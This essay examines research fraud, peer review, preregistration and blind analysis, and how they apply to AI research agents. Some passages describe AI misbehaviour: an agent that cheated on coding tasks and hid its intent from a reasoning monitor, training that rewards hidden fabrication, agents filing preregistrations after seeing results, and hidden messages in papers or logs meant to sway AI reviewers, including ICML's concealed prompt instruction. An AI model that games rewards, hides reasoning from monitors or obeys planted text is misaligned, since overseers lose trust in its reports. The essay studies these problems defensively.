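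The penalty for those who get caught is therefore often severe, but the chance of getting caught is probably very low. Stern and colleagues compared the roughly 2 per cent of scientists who admit to having falsified data with the less than 0.02 per cent of publications that journals retract for misconduct. These figures don't give a detection rate, because one counts people and the other counts papers. But if only 1 per cent of fabrications came to light, as Stern and colleagues also supposed, the threat of losing a career worth $1 million would deter only frauds worth less than $10,000.

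### Weak evidence that penalties deter

None of these studies shows that penalties prevent misconduct, because nobody can count the scientists who considered fabricating data and decided against it. The Dutch survey found only a correlation between expected detection and less fabrication. There is also little sign of success across whole fields. Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers* includes a summary of a 2025 study that found systematic research fraud is outpacing the measures against it.

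The evidence on deterrence is much stronger for ordinary crime. In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviewed this research and concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. In one randomised experiment, doubling police patrols in high-crime places reduced calls about crime by 6 to 13 per cent. By contrast, a careful study in Florida found no clear drop in offending at 18, when penalties rise sharply. One explanation is that an arrest already brings disapproval from family and friends and a loss of standing, whatever the court decides. Another, from the US Office of Justice Programs, is that offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes.

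Nagin attributes most of the effect of policing to the visible presence of officers before a crime happens, and little to better investigation afterwards. In research, this would favour routine checks of data during a project over inquiries years later. One weakness of this comparison is that fabricating data resembles fraud more than robbery. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robberies rose sharply, but crimes such as fraud were less affected.

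A scientist's career may also be a reason to cheat. Suppose a researcher's contract is about to end, and without a striking result she has only a 10 per cent chance of staying in science. If a fabricated result would secure her a job unless it was detected, the chance of detection would have to exceed 90 per cent before honesty gave her a better chance of staying, because she would probably lose her career anyway. Stern and colleagues found that researchers' funding had started to fall before the official finding of misconduct. They suggest that university investigations had already damaged the researchers' work, or that financial stress makes misconduct more likely.

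### What an agent cannot lose

Many of the US National Science Foundation fellows who described how to punish scientists for distorting the scientific record suggested a permanent public record of the offence, according to *NSF Fellows’ perceptions about incentives, research misconduct, and scientific integrity*. Some wanted to attach it to the scientist's ORCID, an identifier that stays with a researcher for life. An agent has no such lasting identity, because its operator can rename it, rewrite its prompt or switch it to another model, and two agents with different names may run on the same model.

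An agent also has no career to lose, and it won't know about a past penalty unless someone tells it. A retraction doesn't change its model's weights, so threatening it with disgrace makes little sense. But it has no expiring contract either, so it lacks one of the strongest reasons humans have to fabricate results, unless reward in training has a similar effect.

Copies of one model share habits, which makes them easier to catch collectively. Suppose an operator audits a random 2 per cent of an agent's 1,000 projects, and each audit reliably exposes fabrication. If the agent fabricates in 100 projects, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. One fabricated result is a reason to recheck everything the same pipeline produced, whereas one scientist's fraud is little evidence about other scientists.

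The operator can then withdraw the pipeline. This resembles what criminologists call incapacitation, in which prison keeps an offender from committing crimes outside it. Incapacitation doesn't depend on fear of punishment, so it works on software too. The replacement also needs checking, especially if it uses the same model.

### Penalties in training may teach concealment

A developer can also penalise misconduct during reinforcement learning. Unlike deterrence, this doesn't require the agent to foresee the penalty, because training makes behaviour that earned a low reward less likely. The deterrence formula still describes which behaviour earns more reward, and the developer can make the penalty as large as they like. Becker's policy of rare detection and enormous penalties might therefore seem possible after all.

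It fails if the checker makes mistakes. Suppose a fabricated positive result earns 10 points and an honest null result earns 2. The checker catches crude fabrication half the time and carefully hidden fabrication 1 per cent of the time, but it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest work. With a penalty of 100 points, the average rewards are:

| Behaviour | Reward before penalty | Chance of penalty | Average reward |
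|---|---|---|---|
| Honest null result | 2 | 1% | 1 |
| Crude fabrication | 10 | 50% | −40 |
| Hidden fabrication | 10 | 1% | 9 |

Training would discourage crude fabrication and encourage hidden fabrication. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because it would lower the rewards for honest work and hidden fabrication equally. Deterrence depends on how much more often the checker flags fabrication than honest work.

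In an experiment at OpenAI, described in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on programming tasks in which it could cheat. A second model read the agent's written reasoning, and the agent lost reward when that reasoning revealed cheating. A little of this training made the agent more capable and better behaved. With too much, the agent still cheated at a significant rate but hid its intention in its reasoning. The penalty was for what the agent wrote about its plans, so the experiment does not show that penalising the cheating itself would have had the same effect. But it does suggest that developers who want to use an agent's stated reasons as evidence should avoid training on them.

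A developer can also make it safe for a model to admit misconduct. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-Thinking follow its answers with a separate confession of any instructions it had broken. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affected the reward for the answer. When the model had lied or left out a failing in its answer, it often confessed, and training modestly improved the honesty of its confessions. Similarly, Lu and colleagues found that scientists who reported their own errors kept their citations. In both cases, unconfessed faults stay hidden unless someone checks independently.

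### Making people answer for the agent

The people behind an agent still have careers and money to lose. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors ruled out chatbots as authors because chatbots cannot take responsibility for a paper's accuracy and integrity. In 2026 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, likewise made authors and reviewers responsible for the output of any language model they use. They must disclose that use, and the organisers reject papers that used language models extensively without disclosing it.

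Rules that hold authors responsible for an agent's output, whatever they knew, close a gap in the usual definition of misconduct. Under US federal rules, fabrication is misconduct only if someone commits it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. An operator whose agent swapped a dataset without reporting it could truthfully plead ignorance. Holding authors responsible anyway gives them a reason to check the output.

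Developers are less directly involved in the finished paper than the people who publish it. A reputation for fabrication could drive away their customers, and a court might hold them liable for harm, but both depend on someone tracing the fault to the model, and the operator's choice of prompts and tools may also have contributed. Some users will also prefer a model that supplies striking findings, so reputation can reward a developer whose model fabricates them.

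In 2026, ICML, the machine-learning conference whose papers SAI Labs reran, went furthest in punishing people, though for using AI in peer review and not in research. Authors had to nominate a reviewer with each submission, and ICML had announced that it might reject all the papers of any reviewer who failed in their duties. Some reviewers had agreed not to use language models. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers put an instruction in each PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any model that read it to include in the review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000.

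The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 of these reviewers, and a person checked every case. They rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions, belonging to 398 of the reviewers. They estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged even one review. In deciding, they did not judge the reviewers' intentions or the quality of the reviews.

Hundreds of these reviewers broke the rule even though they had accepted it and had their own papers at stake. The trick was publicly known for almost the whole review period, though some of them may not have heard of it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the trick was easy to evade and may have caught only the most careless, so the true number of violations is unknown. It is also unknown how many reviewers the threat of punishment deterred.

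Rejecting a paper hurts a researcher who spent a year on it much more than it would hurt an operator whose agent had written a hundred papers in a week, with the other 99 still under review. For agent-written research, the penalty would have to apply to the operator, for example by covering all of their submissions, as ICML's rule allows.

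## How often does peer review catch errors and fraud?

Journals and conferences normally put a paper through peer review before publishing it, which means they ask a few experts to read it and advise whether to accept it. Many papers get no other outside check before publication. Reviewers let through the frauds of Stapel, Schön and Fujii, but a few famous cases don't show how often reviewers catch problems. To measure that, researchers have planted errors in manuscripts and counted how many the reviewers reported.

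### Planted errors

In a study published in 1998, William Baxt and colleagues sent a made-up drug trial with 10 major and 13 minor errors to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors on average, and 68 per cent did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another study published that year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues put eight weaknesses into a paper for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, and 221 reviewers found an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names from the reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a clear difference.

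The largest experiment also took place at the *BMJ*. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports on 607 reviewers who were sent three papers over several months, each with nine major and five minor errors. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The error they noticed most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, but fewer than 40 per cent of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection mentioned it.

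Training helped only a little. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), some of these reviewers attended a one-day workshop and others studied a training package at home. On the next paper, the two groups found on average 2.96 and 3.14 major errors respectively, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers. Six months later the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reviewed ten trials and concluded that training may have little or no effect on the quality of reviews.

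These counts probably understate how many errors reviewers can find, because a reviewer who has found three serious errors has enough to recommend rejection and may stop looking. Of the untrained reviewers, 76 per cent recommended rejecting the second paper, although they found fewer than a quarter of its major errors.

Journals also use more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each independently find 29 per cent of the major errors, together they will find 1 − 0.71³, or 64 per cent, and miss about three of the nine. The real share found is probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors.

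Reviewers seem to be less careful when a paper reports a positive result. Researchers planted errors in an invented trial report and sent reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions, identical except that the main result was positive in one and showed no difference in the other. Among the 210 who replied, those who read the no-difference version found an average of 0.85 errors, and those who read the positive version found 0.41. Reviewers also rated the methods higher in the positive version, although the methods were identical. An agent trained to produce striking results would benefit from this bias even if it hid nothing.

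### A spoof paper

Reviewers can't catch errors or fraud if the journal never consults them. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon invented a biologist at a fictitious institute and wrote a paper in his name about a cancer drug from lichen. According to *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* in Science, anyone who knew more than school chemistry should have seen immediately that the paper's experiments were worthless. Bohannon sent versions of the paper to 304 open-access journals, which make papers free to read and often charge authors to publish.

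The BMJ (2013) reported that 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it by the time Bohannon published his results. Most of them decided without peer review. Only 36 submissions drew comments that recognised the flaws, and 16 of those journals accepted the paper anyway. The experiment is therefore better evidence about journals that skip or ignore review than about how well reviewers catch errors. Bohannon agreed with Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013) that the lack of a control group was a limitation. He had not sent the paper to subscription journals, so the results don't show whether they would have done better.

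### Two committees for the same paper

Reviewers at good venues often disagree. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both.

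The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23.0 per cent of them. Two committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would be expected to disagree on 35.1 per cent. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6 per cent of the time.

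Little of this disagreement seems to have been about errors. The committees split on 203 papers, but the organisers turned down only four of these for a fatal flaw, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Most of the other splits were presumably over taste or borderline merit. Even perfect agreement would not prove that the reviewers were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by the number of references.

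Randomness in peer review helps anyone who submits a lot of papers. In the 2021 experiment, each committee accepted 14.9 per cent of the papers that the other rejected. Few human teams have 100 rejected papers to resubmit, but an operator of AI research agents might. If those papers are typical of rejected papers and the operator resubmits them unchanged to an equally selective conference, about 15 will get in.

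### Why fraud gets through

Nobody knows what share of fabricated papers reviewers stop, because rejected papers usually leave no public record. The share is probably small, because reviewers generally assume that the authors did what they say they did, and rarely see the data or code. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, writes in an essay reprinted as CrossFit's *Peer Review* that it is "vanishingly rare" for a reviewer to ask for the raw data and repeat the analyses.

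Planted errors are also easier to find than fraud because they appear in the manuscript. A reviewer can see from the methods section that a trial assigned its patients badly, but a fabricator can describe flawless methods for a trial that never took place.

P-hacking is hidden in a similar way. A reviewer sees only the analysis the researcher chose to report, not the ones that failed, and the reported analysis may be reasonable. Every statement in Simmons and colleagues' write-up of the Beatles experiment was true, so a reviewer who checked each one would have found nothing wrong.

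### Auditing the logs

A trace log can show the attempts that the paper leaves out. Luo and colleagues tested how much such logs help an auditor detect four faults: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics and selecting results by their test scores. For each fault, they assembled 200 agent-run projects, half of which had it. Where the agents had rarely or never committed a fault, the researchers added it by hand and changed the logs to match.

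The auditor, a language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, received rules for detecting one fault and had to decide whether a project had it, using either the paper alone or the paper, logs and code together.

| Fault | Correct, paper alone | Correct, with logs and code | Faulty projects missed, with logs and code | Sound projects flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 13% | 42% |
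| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 17% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 24% | 29% |
| Selection on test scores | 53.5% | 70.0% | 33% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 22% | 30% |

Half the projects were faulty, so an auditor would be right about 50 per cent of the time by tossing a coin or by calling every project sound. An accuracy of 51.4 per cent is hardly better. With only the paper, the model flagged 47 per cent of the faulty projects and 44 per cent of the sound ones, so a flag was almost no evidence of a fault.

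An auditor with 74 per cent accuracy still makes many mistakes, and a larger share of its flags are wrong when faults are less common than in this test. Suppose one paper in ten at a conference has a particular fault. Among 1,000 papers, the auditor would flag 78 of the 100 faulty ones and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so only 22 per cent of its flags would be right. If all four checks are run and they make mistakes independently, a paper with none of these faults has a 77 per cent chance of at least one flag. A flag from such an auditor is a reason for a person to look at the paper, but is nowhere near enough to reject it.

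Luo and colleagues did not test human reviewers, who might do better than this model with the paper alone. They also supplied the logs and code together, so it is unclear which helped more. Newer models would probably read both more accurately. But no human or model can tell from a paper alone that the agent discarded 19 runs if the paper gives no hint of them.

### More errors in more papers

Automated checking works fairly well for errors that are visible in the paper itself. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or tables that contradict the text, in 2,500 published machine-learning papers that had passed peer review. GPT-5 flagged an average of 3.8 mistakes per NeurIPS paper from 2021 and 5.9 per paper from 2025. Most were minor, but 30.8 per cent of the NeurIPS papers had at least one that might affect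 how readers interpret or use the work.

The researchers checked 316 of the flagged mistakes themselves and confirmed 263, or 83.2 per cent. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60 per cent. If both rates apply generally, 5.9 flags in a paper correspond to roughly eight real mistakes, of which the checker found about 4.9. Some of the increase may come from longer files, because NeurIPS only recently began requiring authors to put appendices in the same file as the paper, but the count also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages.

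The evidence is too thin to say how much of the rise in errors comes from authors and how much from reviewers. Authors in a hurry may be making more mistakes, and reviewers may be overworked. Bianchi and colleagues note that submissions to ICLR grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026, but conferences have also recruited more reviewers, so these totals do not show how many papers each person has to read. The NeurIPS experiments found no clear loss of consistency in reviewing between 2014 and 2021, although submissions had grown more than fivefold.

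According to *FLAWS* (2025), the AI conference AAAI added model-written reviews to the human ones for its 2026 meeting. How well a model finds errors seems to depend on its instructions. *FLAWS* cites an experiment by Liu and Shah in which GPT-4 struggled to identify flaws when told only to review a paper, and did better when told to look for errors. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) reports that models in this experiment found the planted error in 7 of 13 papers.

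### Other reasons to have reviewers

Defenders of peer review reply that, besides catching errors, it improves papers and helps editors decide which ones matter. There is some evidence that it improves papers. Researchers compared the submitted and published versions of about 90 trial reports and found that most changes requested by reviewers had improved the reporting. In 27 cases, the authors had toned down their conclusions to fit the results. A few requests had made the papers worse.

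Software can provide some of this help before submission. Qazinform reports a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to ICML 2026. Of these, 35 per cent said that Google's Paper Assistant Tool had found errors in their manuscripts, and 31 per cent said that its feedback had led them to run more experiments.

Reviewers seem worse at judging importance. Among the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citations seven years later. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores did get more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but not good ones. Citations are only a rough measure of importance. Even a filter that only removes poor papers would be useful for agents' work. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, human reviewers rejected both agent-written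 papers for poor research judgement, a flaw that an audit for p-hacking or leakage could easily have missed.

### What to ask for, and what it costs

A reviewer of an agent's paper should ask for the data, the code and the complete trace log, including every discarded run. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for such papers. The logs must also cover every time the operator ran the agent, because the log of the most impressive run would not show that the operator had picked it from several.

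Operators can supply the files with little effort if the pipeline already saves them, though a company may not want outsiders to read its prompts and code. Reading the files takes much more work. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviewers in the *BMJ* training trial spent just under two hours on each manuscript, and they had no logs to read. An agent's log may be many times longer than its paper, so a program would usually have to go through it first.

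People would have to check what the program flags. In the example of 1,000 papers, the auditor raises 348 flags for one kind of fault. If a person needs two hours to check each flag, checking them all takes about 700 hours, or nine hours for every real fault found. Rerunning the experiments usually costs even more, as SAI Labs' estimates for the ICML papers suggest. A conference could limit the expense by having a program audit every log, asking people to check only the most serious flags, and rerunning a small random sample of papers. It could also pay outsiders to look for errors.

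An agent may also learn to influence an auditor that reads its log. Luo and colleagues cite a report that human researchers have hidden messages in their papers to win favourable reviews from AI systems, and a demonstration that this works well. A long log has plenty of room for such messages. Ordinary programs are safer for counting the runs, listing the files an agent opened and adding up its processor time, because they do not follow instructions written in the log.

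## Does preregistration reduce p-hacking, and would it bind an agent?

Preregistration lets a peer reviewer compare the analysis in a paper with the plan the researcher filed before seeing the results. How much this helps depends on how detailed the plan is and whether anyone checks that the researcher followed it.

### What a plan has to fix

A plan rules out p-hacking only if it settles every choice that could change the result. Here are two plans for the same trial of a blood-pressure drug.

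| Choice | Vague plan | Binding plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The drug improves blood pressure | Systolic pressure (the higher of the two usual readings) will be lower with the drug than with a placebo |
| Outcome | Blood pressure at follow-up | Average of three seated readings at week 12 |
| Sample | Adults with high blood pressure | 200 adults aged 40 to 75 with systolic pressure of at least 140, assigned to drug or placebo at random |
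| Exclusions | Unreliable data | Only patients with no reading at week 12 |
| Stopping rule | When enough patients have taken part | After 200 patients, with no test before then |
| Test | A suitable comparison of the groups | Two-sided t-test at the 0.05 level, with no adjustment for age or sex |

Suppose the researcher records both blood-pressure readings at weeks 4, 8 and 12. She can keep or drop patients who missed doses, and she can adjust for age or not. The vague plan therefore permits 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 analyses. If they were independent and the drug did nothing, the chance of at least one significant result would be 71 per cent. The analyses overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still well above the 5 per cent under the binding plan.

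Many studies involve far more choices than this. *Variability in Preprocessing and Analysis of the Error‐Related Negativity* reviewed 202 studies of a brain signal that follows mistakes and found 163 different combinations of the core steps for cleaning the recordings. Of 295 studies since 2015, only 13 had a preregistered plan that covered at least some of the cleaning.

Binney (2025) describes a plan uploaded to a public repository as the lightest form of preregistration and the easiest to change. The strictest form is the registered report, which a journal reviews before the results exist.

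### Heart trials and economics trials

The most striking evidence for registration comes from heart medicine. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later trials. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

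In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If they had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported success in almost half of the trials, which is not far below the earlier rate.

The comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether later trials had tested drugs against tougher competitors and found that about 60 per cent used a placebo in both periods. The outcomes did change: about half of the earlier trials measured something like blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, while most later ones counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, which are harder to prevent. But even among trials that counted such events, the proportion that found a benefit fell from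 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. Better routine care or a shortage of good new drugs may explain part of the fall.

Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested whether the detail of the plan matters in economics. For *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, they collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading journals. P-hacking tends to leave too many results just past the significance threshold and too few just short of it, so they looked for this pattern in trials with and without registration. Registration alone made no meaningful difference, but trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking.

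This makes sense, because a basic registration may announce little more than that a trial will take place. Brodeur and colleagues also counted a trial as preregistered if the researchers registered it at any time before it ended, by which time some of them may already have seen data. The result for complete plans is a correlation, and economists who write detailed plans may be more careful anyway. Registration also had little p-hacking to reduce, because it is relatively uncommon in randomised trials in economics.

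Ordinary preregistration has a mixed record in psychology as well. When researchers paired 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, the preregistered ones did not have a lower share of positive results, but they typically had larger samples.

### Departures from the plan

Even a detailed plan achieves little if researchers depart from it and readers don't notice. Clayson, Carbine and colleagues, in *A registered report of preregistration practices in studies of electroencephalogram (EEG)*, checked how closely brain-recording studies had followed their plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that the team found 385 registered studies, of which 92 had led to published papers. Only 15 of the 92 fully followed their plans, and on average the papers matched 60 per cent of what the researchers had registered. Clayson thinks busy researchers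 neglect to report small changes that they expect to make no difference, and he does not suspect fraud.

The other 293 studies may be unfinished, abandoned, or unpublished with null results, but the registry still shows that someone planned them.

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, found that only 2 of 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science* had no deviations from their plans. In one other study the researchers disclosed every deviation, and in nine they disclosed none.

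*A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* points out that deviating from a preregistered plan can improve a study, for instance when an assumption behind the planned test turns out to be false. But readers need to know about the change to judge how demanding the test still was.

### A retracted paper about good practice

Some leading advocates of preregistration had to withdraw a paper over plans they had not preregistered. The paper, *High replicability of newly-discovered social-behavioral findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023), tested 16 new findings from four laboratories. It reported that they replicated at a high rate and presented this as a success for preregistration, large samples and open materials. The team included Brian Nosek, the head of the Center for Open Science, and Leif Nelson, who co-wrote *False-Positive Psychology*.

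*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024. According to the retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the researchers had not preregistered the measures and analyses that supported the title's claim, although the paper said they had. They had chosen outcome measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data" and had misstated what the project was designed to test.

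Two critics, Bak-Coleman and Devezer, prompted an investigation of the paper that lasted more than seven months. Jessica Hullman (2024) reviewed the paper for the investigation and describes doing so in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. She looked for the pilot-study plans that the paper said existed and found only a handful. Two peer reviewers had complained about missing details on the pilots before publication. According to a comment on her post, the researchers planned a new submission and seemed to dispute some of the objections.

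A paper can therefore draw on preregistered experiments and still make a headline claim that no plan covers. Readers who saw the word "preregistered" would have had to search the project's files to learn this.

### Bad theories and unplanned discoveries

Hullman also warns researchers not to expect preregistration to turn their results into solid science. Preregistering an unlikely hypothesis does not make it more likely to be true. If only ten of 1,000 preregistered hypotheses are true and the studies have power 0.8, then by Ioannidis's formula only 14 per cent of the positive findings will be true, even if the researchers follow every plan exactly.

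A commenter on Hullman's post agrees that preregistration cannot fix bad science, but argues that it helps indirectly by making strong-looking results harder to get from a sloppy study, which gives researchers less reason to run one.

Some scientists also fear that strict plans discourage exploration. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, replies that researchers can explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory, and can then file a new plan to confirm a surprising one. This answer is more convincing when experiments are easy to repeat. An agent can often run another experiment the same day, whereas few funders would repeat a ten-year heart trial to confirm an unexpected result.

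### Filing late, and filing a thousand plans

Brodeur and colleagues note that a thorough plan takes time, which especially burdens researchers with few assistants. An agent can write one in minutes. It can also write the analysis program in advance and test it on made-up data, so the plan settles every exclusion and adjustment. Another program can then list every difference between the registered code and the code the agent ran. By contrast, Clayson's team had to score each paper against its plan on eight criteria.

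But an agent's speed also makes preregistration easier to abuse. A heart trial takes years, so a plan dated before the trial began is good evidence that nobody knew the result. An agent might run an experiment in four minutes, look at the outcome and then file a plan that predicts it, and the plan would still be older than the paper. Vaccaro proposes that researchers attest that they have not started collecting data, but concedes that this doesn't guarantee compliance.

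An agent can also follow every plan and still mislead readers. If it files 1,000 plans to test effects that do not exist, about 50 of the tests will be significant at the 5% threshold. The operator can publish one of those 50 with its plan and never mention the other 999 tests. This is publication bias, but the plan makes the published result look more trustworthy.

To expose plans filed after the experiment, a registry must record both when the agent filed the plan and when it first ran the experiment or opened the data. As with the trace log, this record should come from the software that executes the agent's commands. The registry should also store a digital fingerprint of the plan and code, a short string that changes if anyone alters the files. Earlier runs need not disqualify a plan if the registered test uses new data, but readers should be able to see those runs. An operator could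 also withhold the data until the agent has filed its plan.

To expose selective publication, the registry must link every plan to an operator whose identity it has verified, keep the plan permanently, and record the result or that none arrived. A reader could then look up how many plans the operator had filed on a question and what came of each. Existing registries do part of this. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) reports that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that the Open Science Framework makes plans public after an embargo. An agent could probably reword its plans to get past a duplicate check, which is one reason to verify operators.

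No registry can record an experiment that an operator secretly runs on another computer. Independent researchers could detect some of these cases by repeating a random sample of registered experiments with new data, since results selected in secret would often fail to replicate.

### Proposals from 2026

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes a public registry for agents that act as researchers. Before any simulation or automated laboratory test, the pipeline would automatically send the agent's hypothesis to the registry in machine-readable form, so skipping registration would take a deliberate act. Developers could also train later agents on the record of failed hypotheses, which journals rarely publish.

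Nobody seems to have tested whether such a registry would reduce false findings. The proposal also focuses on hypotheses, but the evidence from economics suggests the registry would need complete analysis plans.

Vaccaro's proposal covers experiments on AI agents, such as studies of how they negotiate. She ran an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull later estimates towards it, in 2,430 versions that differed in the model, the prompt and other details. Depending on the version, a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, none or the reverse. In her template, researchers therefore state the exact model version, the full wording of every prompt, and how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. For research agents, a trace log could record those earlier trials automatically.

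She also answers Horton and colleagues, who doubted in 2023 that preregistration has any benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that cheap experiments make it easier to keep searching for a version that works, so researchers need the constraint more. The same reasoning applies when the researcher is an agent.

Thomas and colleagues consider the use of language models as measuring tools. A researcher might ask a model to judge from food diaries whether people ate less after some treatment, and reword the prompt until the answers support her claim. Because the model is always available, the date on a preregistered plan doesn't show that she hadn't already tried the analysis. They propose filing the analysis with rules for which future models qualify, then running it on the first qualifying model that a company releases. In the period they studied, the median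 wait for a qualifying model was about ten days.

The researchers tested this with 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, using two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models picked out AI-written texts among peer reviews from 2020, which the researchers assumed people had written. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the peer review task and 32 of 44 for the food diary task. In a preregistered test on a newly released model, 6 of 7 false effects disappeared.

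The diary result is less impressive than it looks. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day at least 53 per cent of the time, although 59 per cent was needed for statistical significance. About a quarter of all diary results reached 53 per cent, so roughly three-quarters of the false effects would disappear even if success on one model were unrelated to success on the next. The researcher loses the benefit of her search, as intended, but still has about a one-in-four chance of crossing this low threshold.

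Thomas and colleagues suggest building their protocol into research agents that use language models in their analyses. The principle also applies to other kinds of data. An agent cannot have fitted its plan to final test data that did not exist when it filed the plan, however many experiments it ran before.

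## Can results be hidden until the analysis is fixed?

A preregistered plan has to settle every choice before anyone sees the results. Many experimenters can't do that, because they discover their equipment's faults only by studying the data it recorded. Blind analysis lets them look at the data and make choices as they go, while keeping the result hidden from them until the analysis is fixed.

### Why physicists distrust themselves

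In 1932 the physicist Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The calculation required the angle between the electron source and the detector, so he asked his machinist to make it close to 340 degrees but not exactly 340. Not knowing the exact angle kept him from calculating the ratio until he had finished everything else. Klein and Roodman quote his warning in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* that it is easy to "unconsciously work toward a certain value".

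Four measurements of the speed of light between 1930 and 1940 came out about 17 kilometres per second too low. A later study of their errors suggested that one reason was that investigators stop looking for mistakes once their result is close to the accepted value. Edge's *Blind Analysis* describes the same habit more generally. Physicists scrutinise surprising results and find the errors in them, but they trust expected results and leave the errors in place.

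Klein and Roodman looked for this pattern in more recent measurements of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron. They calculated a total for how far the results lay from a given value, allowing for each result's stated uncertainty. The total should be about 83 if the results scatter around that value as their uncertainties predict. It was 131.2 for the averages published before each measurement and 249.7 for the modern values, so the results were closer to the earlier averages. This is suggestive at best, since Klein and Roodman chose the measurements themselves and call the effect "not striking". An unnoticed flaw in a technique that several laboratories shared could also produce the pattern.

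Even a slight bias in selecting events can produce a false discovery. Suppose a search starts with 2,500 background events and applies ten selection rules in turn, each of which should keep 90 per cent of the events that reach it. About 872 events should survive, give or take 30. If a physicist watches the result while tuning the rules, and each rule keeps 1 per cent more events than it should, about 963 survive. The excess is three times the expected chance variation, although there is no signal. Klein and Roodman concede that biasing ten rules by this much would take some effort or luck.

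### Four ways to hide an answer

Physicists searching for a rare decay can hide the region of the data where it would appear. Around 1990 the E791 collaboration at Brookhaven National Laboratory searched for a forbidden decay of a particle called the kaon. They drew a box around the masses and momenta that such decays would have, and hid the events inside it. They chose their selection rules using events outside the box, and opened it only when the rules were final. The box was empty, so they reported an upper limit on how often the decay happens. If they had seen the events earlier, they could have found a reason to keep or discard almost any of them, because nearly every event has something odd about it.

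For a precise measurement, a program can add a secret offset to the result. The KTeV collaboration did this when it measured a tiny asymmetry between matter and antimatter in kaon decays, on which two earlier experiments had disagreed. Its software showed

displayed value = (+1 or −1) × true value + C

where the program drew both the sign and the constant C at random. The typical size of C was at least 30 times the precision that the collaboration was aiming for.

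Suppose a researcher uses the same method to estimate by how many points a drug lowers patients' blood pressure, and hopes for about 5. The program randomly picks an offset of 7.3 and a minus sign.

| Stage of the analysis | True drop | Displayed with offset only | Displayed with offset and minus sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 2.0 | 9.3 | 5.3 |
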